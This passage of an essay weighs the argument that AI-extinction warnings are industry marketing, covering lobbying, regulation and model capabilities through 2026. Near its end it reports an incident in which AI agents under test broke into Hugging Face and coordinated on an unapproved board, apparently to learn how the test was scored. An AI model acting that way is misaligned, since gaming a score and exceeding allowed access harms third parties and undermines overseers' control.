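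### The same ancestors and opposite laws

Torres counts both Yudkowsky and Andreessen as TESCREALists, and Andreessen for a while used the word to describe himself on Twitter. According to Torres, people like Yudkowsky and people like Andreessen differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying, similarly, that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

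Even Yudkowsky may well hope for something similar to what Andreessen wants in the very long run. He told an interviewer that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life, but added that people do not face that choice now.

They want opposite laws, however. Yudkowsky would stop AI research indefinitely and supports a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that broke the ban. Andreessen considers developing AI a moral duty and thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Both hope humanity will settle space, but their disagreement about how likely AI is to cause disaster determines whether they would let AI companies keep operating. Torres, who rejects all the TESCREAL ideologies, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer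 to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on whether to stop AI research, the most important question of AI policy.

The TESCREAL label is most accurate as a claim about shared history. The same people appear in several of the movements, and some of the same donors funded both AI companies and warnings about AI. The evidence for shared beliefs is more mixed. Many leading figures agree that AGI is possible and would transform the world, but they disagree about whether anyone can build it safely, and many ordinary effective altruists care more about malaria than about AGI.

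Gerard's argument depends on whether anyone gains from the warnings about AI doom. For the milder version, in which sincere people unintentionally help AI companies, he has to show that the companies gain. To show that the warnings are a sales technique, he also has to show that people spread them because they expect to gain. He could make either case without mentioning Huxley or cosmism, and a shared intellectual history can't replace evidence of the gain. Tallinn comes close to fitting the sales version, since he invested in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. But in 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which is hard to explain if the only aim was for AI companies to make money. Andreessen has a clearer financial interest because he invests in technology companies, but he promotes AI by telling people that the risk of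 doom is very low.

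## Replies from those who take the risk seriously, and the record since 2023

People who take existential risk seriously have often answered the hype argument, but they seldom answer Gerard himself. Most respond to a general suspicion that executives talk about extinction to sell products or delay regulation. Critics on the left popularized this charge, and Republicans such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance later repeated versions of it. One rationalist who did mention Gerard, while discussing how the movement makes enemies, said only that a discussion of race and IQ had alienated him. That may explain some of his hostility, but it doesn't answer his argument about the industry. The general replies still apply to much of what he and Castor wrote.

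### Whether the companies mean it

The simplest reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. Yudkowsky was giving them well before DeepMind, the oldest of today's leading AI companies, was founded in 2010. But this only counts against people who think the industry invented the warnings, and Castor and Gerard themselves trace the warnings to Yudkowsky.

Gerard could make better use of Gebru's point that fear of AI led people to start AI companies. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) gives more of the history. Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy,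 joined OpenAI's board. Effective altruists also let AI companies recruit at their conferences.

Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists whether their campaign might inspire people to build what they feared. Both thought it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, likewise complains that people who wanted to slow AI down have only sped it up.

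This history is good evidence for the milder version of Gerard's argument, because it includes specific people, meetings and sums of money, and everyone involved could have been sincere. It doesn't show how much later the same technology would have arrived without the warnings, since Google was already investing in AI research. It also concerns the founding of the companies, while Castor and Gerard were writing about how an established company sells itself.

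Defenders of the warnings also ask why so few large companies give them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman sounded less alarmed as OpenAI grew, and an essay he published in September 2024 doesn't mention extinction. A month later, while Anthropic was raising money, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay about the good AI could do.

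Gerard could answer that Microsoft and Nvidia had plenty of revenue to show investors, while a young company had to persuade them with a story about the future. That would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic talked about doom more than Microsoft did, but not why their leaders chose to sound cheerful when they needed money.

Some people who take the risk seriously think it is absurd to call doom talk a sales pitch, because a company that persuades people its product might kill everyone also gives them a reason to ban it. This objection holds only if people believe the warning. If most of them take it for boasting, a company can impress investors with little danger that legislators will act.

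In 2026 people did believe a warning from Anthropic. In April the company declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software bugs, and instead gave access to a few organisations so that they could repair their systems. Cal Newport (2026), in *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, thinks this frightening presentation helped to push Anthropic's valuation to a trillion dollars for the first time. In June the company released a version with safeguards. Newport recounts in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* that the Trump administration then put the models on an export-control list, and Anthropic had to disable access for a while.

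So the warning may have brought in money, and it probably contributed to a government's decision to restrict the product. Castor and Gerard had no example of an investor who paid because AI sounded frightening, and this case comes closest. However, Newport infers the cause from the timing. Investors may have paid because the model finds bugs, whatever they thought of the warning.

Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the investment motive only "partly true". He thinks the main cause is cultural. OpenAI and Anthropic came out of a San Francisco circle that had discussed superintelligence for years, and after ChatGPT nearly everyone their leaders knew was talking about the apocalypse. "I don't think they were playing 4D chess," he says. The leaders kept talking the same way after their audience grew to include customers and voters, who were horrified. He cites a Quinnipiac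 survey from March 2026 in which most Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, the reverse of a year earlier. In Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he adds recruitment and regulatory capture to the possible motives but still considers culture the main cause.

In May Newport expected the doom talk to fade, because bankers preparing the companies' share sales would tell them to stop scaring people. Altman had just written that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term. But within weeks Anthropic published a report on AI that might design its own successors and escape human control, so Newport's forecast was wrong, at least about Anthropic. Either its leaders care more about the danger than about their bankers' advice, or the talk doesn't put investors off. Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, prefers a commercial explanation close to Gerard's, and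 describes the coverage of the report as free marketing before a share sale.

Newport also thinks the companies can't defend themselves, whatever their motive. In *Dear AI Companies*, he says that if they believe their warnings, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagrees that a company that believes the warnings must stop. He thinks other companies and authoritarian states would carry on without Anthropic, and that a careful company near the front can pull its competitors towards safer practices. One can accept that Amodei believes this argument even if one doubts it.

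Amodei's account of this pull helps Gerard's argument, though. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and competitors copied the practice after learning it had drawn people away from them. He says he has sometimes seen the same effect with customers. This weakens another common reply, that companies wouldn't pay for safety research if they were only pretending to worry, because such research also attracts engineers and makes models more obedient, which customers want. Giving up revenue or part of a lead for the company's mission is better evidence of sincerity than funding research, and Amodei says Anthropic has done so repeatedly.

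### What the companies asked for and what they fought

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put OpenAI under rules close to the strict ones Altman had asked the Senate for. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Like Altman's proposal, the bill was strict with the richest companies and spared small ones.

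OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta opposed it too. After winning amendments, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

This record supports Gerard's distrust of Altman but not his explanation. If OpenAI had been spreading fear to get itself regulated, it should have welcomed the chance. Gerard could fairly reply that SB 1047 would not have protected OpenAI from competition, because it exempted smaller competitors and would have cost OpenAI money. But Altman's own proposal had the same exemption.

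The industry later spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in 2025, raised more than $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted strict state laws on AI. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen says the danger from AI is tiny. Anthropic, the company that had warned most loudly about the danger, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigned for regulation. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterm elections and the pro-safety groups did well. This spending counts against Gerard's argument, because one would expect the biggest industry fund to use doom talk if that were how the industry got the laws it wants.

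In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the talk worked anyway. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He recalls that the heads of US cigarette companies met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In his view, AI companies do something new by volunteering warnings of enormous future dangers, which make present harms such as discrimination look small and suggest that only the companies can control the technology.

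His best evidence comes from official documents. A US government paper of 2016 and a European Commission paper of 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the Statement on AI Risk, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later.

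The change in official language is real, and it supports Castor and Gerard's fifth premise better than Altman's Senate hearing does. But Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events and cites no document or official that connects them. The law the EU adopted in 2024 also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious dangers and report incidents, which the Commission's 2021 draft didn't. In that respect the new worries came with more regulation of companies like OpenAI. Kayser-Bril's contrast with tobacco doesn't settle the matter either, because people who think the executives are sincere also point out that companies normally hide the dangers of what they sell.

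Anthropic's demands became much stronger in 2026. In June, Amodei (2026) admitted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had mostly asked for transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data about jobs, because nothing stronger had seemed possible. In September he called for a slowdown. In November he outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that builds better AI, though he still opposed a pause.

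AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column, reports that the limits would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. In the column itself, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

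David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. In September he had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, thought the question had exposed them. Anthropic's usual answer is that a company that slows down alone lets less careful ones catch up. But in November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Six weeks is a significant delay for a company in a race, so it is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, though it does very little about the danger.

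Sincere concern about AI risk can still lead to regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company had to wait, the leader might keep its lead. In a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank regulators, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly meets this objection by giving the government power to stop a company.

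Sacks and Gerard make the same accusation but want different policies. Castor and Gerard favoured the European draft law, while Sacks used the charge of capture to oppose a plan for binding rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it, a position closer to Gerard's.

If the companies were using fear to get favourable laws from Washington, they were having little success. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said their September warnings ran into "political intransigence". Curi's *Washington’s message to AI execs* (2026) reported that by late October AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". The companies did get the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei welcomed because it recommended evaluators inside companies. But the accord is voluntary, and Gerard could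 fairly say that an industry would choose voluntary promises for itself.

### Autocomplete after three years

Gerard's technical claims have held up worst. In September 2023 Castor and Gerard dismissed GPT-4 as eight copies of GPT-3 "in a trenchcoat" and concluded that the technology was running out of steam, though they granted that some programmers found AI useful for routine code. Two months later they drew the same conclusion about the whole GPT series.

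Mathematics is a good test of whether a model is only autocomplete, because a proof that merely sounds right is worthless. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

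Models have also proved things that no human had. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Roughly, the proofs establish that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for every table of numbers. Both are written so that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, can verify them. Castor and Gerard wrote that ChatGPT "has no idea of truth or falsity". Even if that still described the newest models, it didn't stop them from proving new results.

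Castor and Gerard predicted in 2023 that the technology would stall, and it didn't. They may still have been right that feeding models more text would not be enough on its own, because much of the later progress came from training them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Castor and Gerard gave a better rule in the same September article, which was to check whether an AI system works before discussing its ethics. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output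 to better human work. Replacing Epoch's researchers with these models would produce worse research, the kind of result Castor and Gerard warned about.

Castor and Gerard's technical forecast failed, but their complaints about how companies use AI at work don't depend on AI being weak. Hagen Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, criticise AI from the left and think their allies spend too much effort exposing exaggeration. An employer can use the threat of replacement to hold down wages even if the software does the job less well, just as cheap furniture took over much of the market without being as good.

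The charge of exaggeration is harder to defend, because it requires a gap between what the sellers claim and what the product can do, and that gap has narrowed a great deal since 2023. Newport told Amanpour and Company that Mythos was not a revolutionary jump in finding software flaws. A month later, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that the model, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that experts had been examining for two years. Newport was talking about software, not cryptography, so he may still be right, but the result makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's warning as publicity.

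None of this proves that extinction is likely. To wipe out humanity, an AI would have to be very capable, pursue something incompatible with human survival, and overcome people's attempts to stop it. The mathematical results are evidence about only the first condition, since a system could prove theorems better than any human and do nothing else.

An incident from July 2026 bears a little on the other two. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI supposedly kept apart had exchanged messages on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been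 trying to find out how the test was scored.

Castor and Gerard had dismissed the drone story on the grounds that nobody would program an AI that way, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The incident shows that capable systems can pursue a score by means their makers didn't intend, and can work together to get past barriers. But the agents were seeking information about a test, and they didn't kill anyone or permanently escape human control. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a more capable system might do both, but they still have to rely on argument to support that claim.
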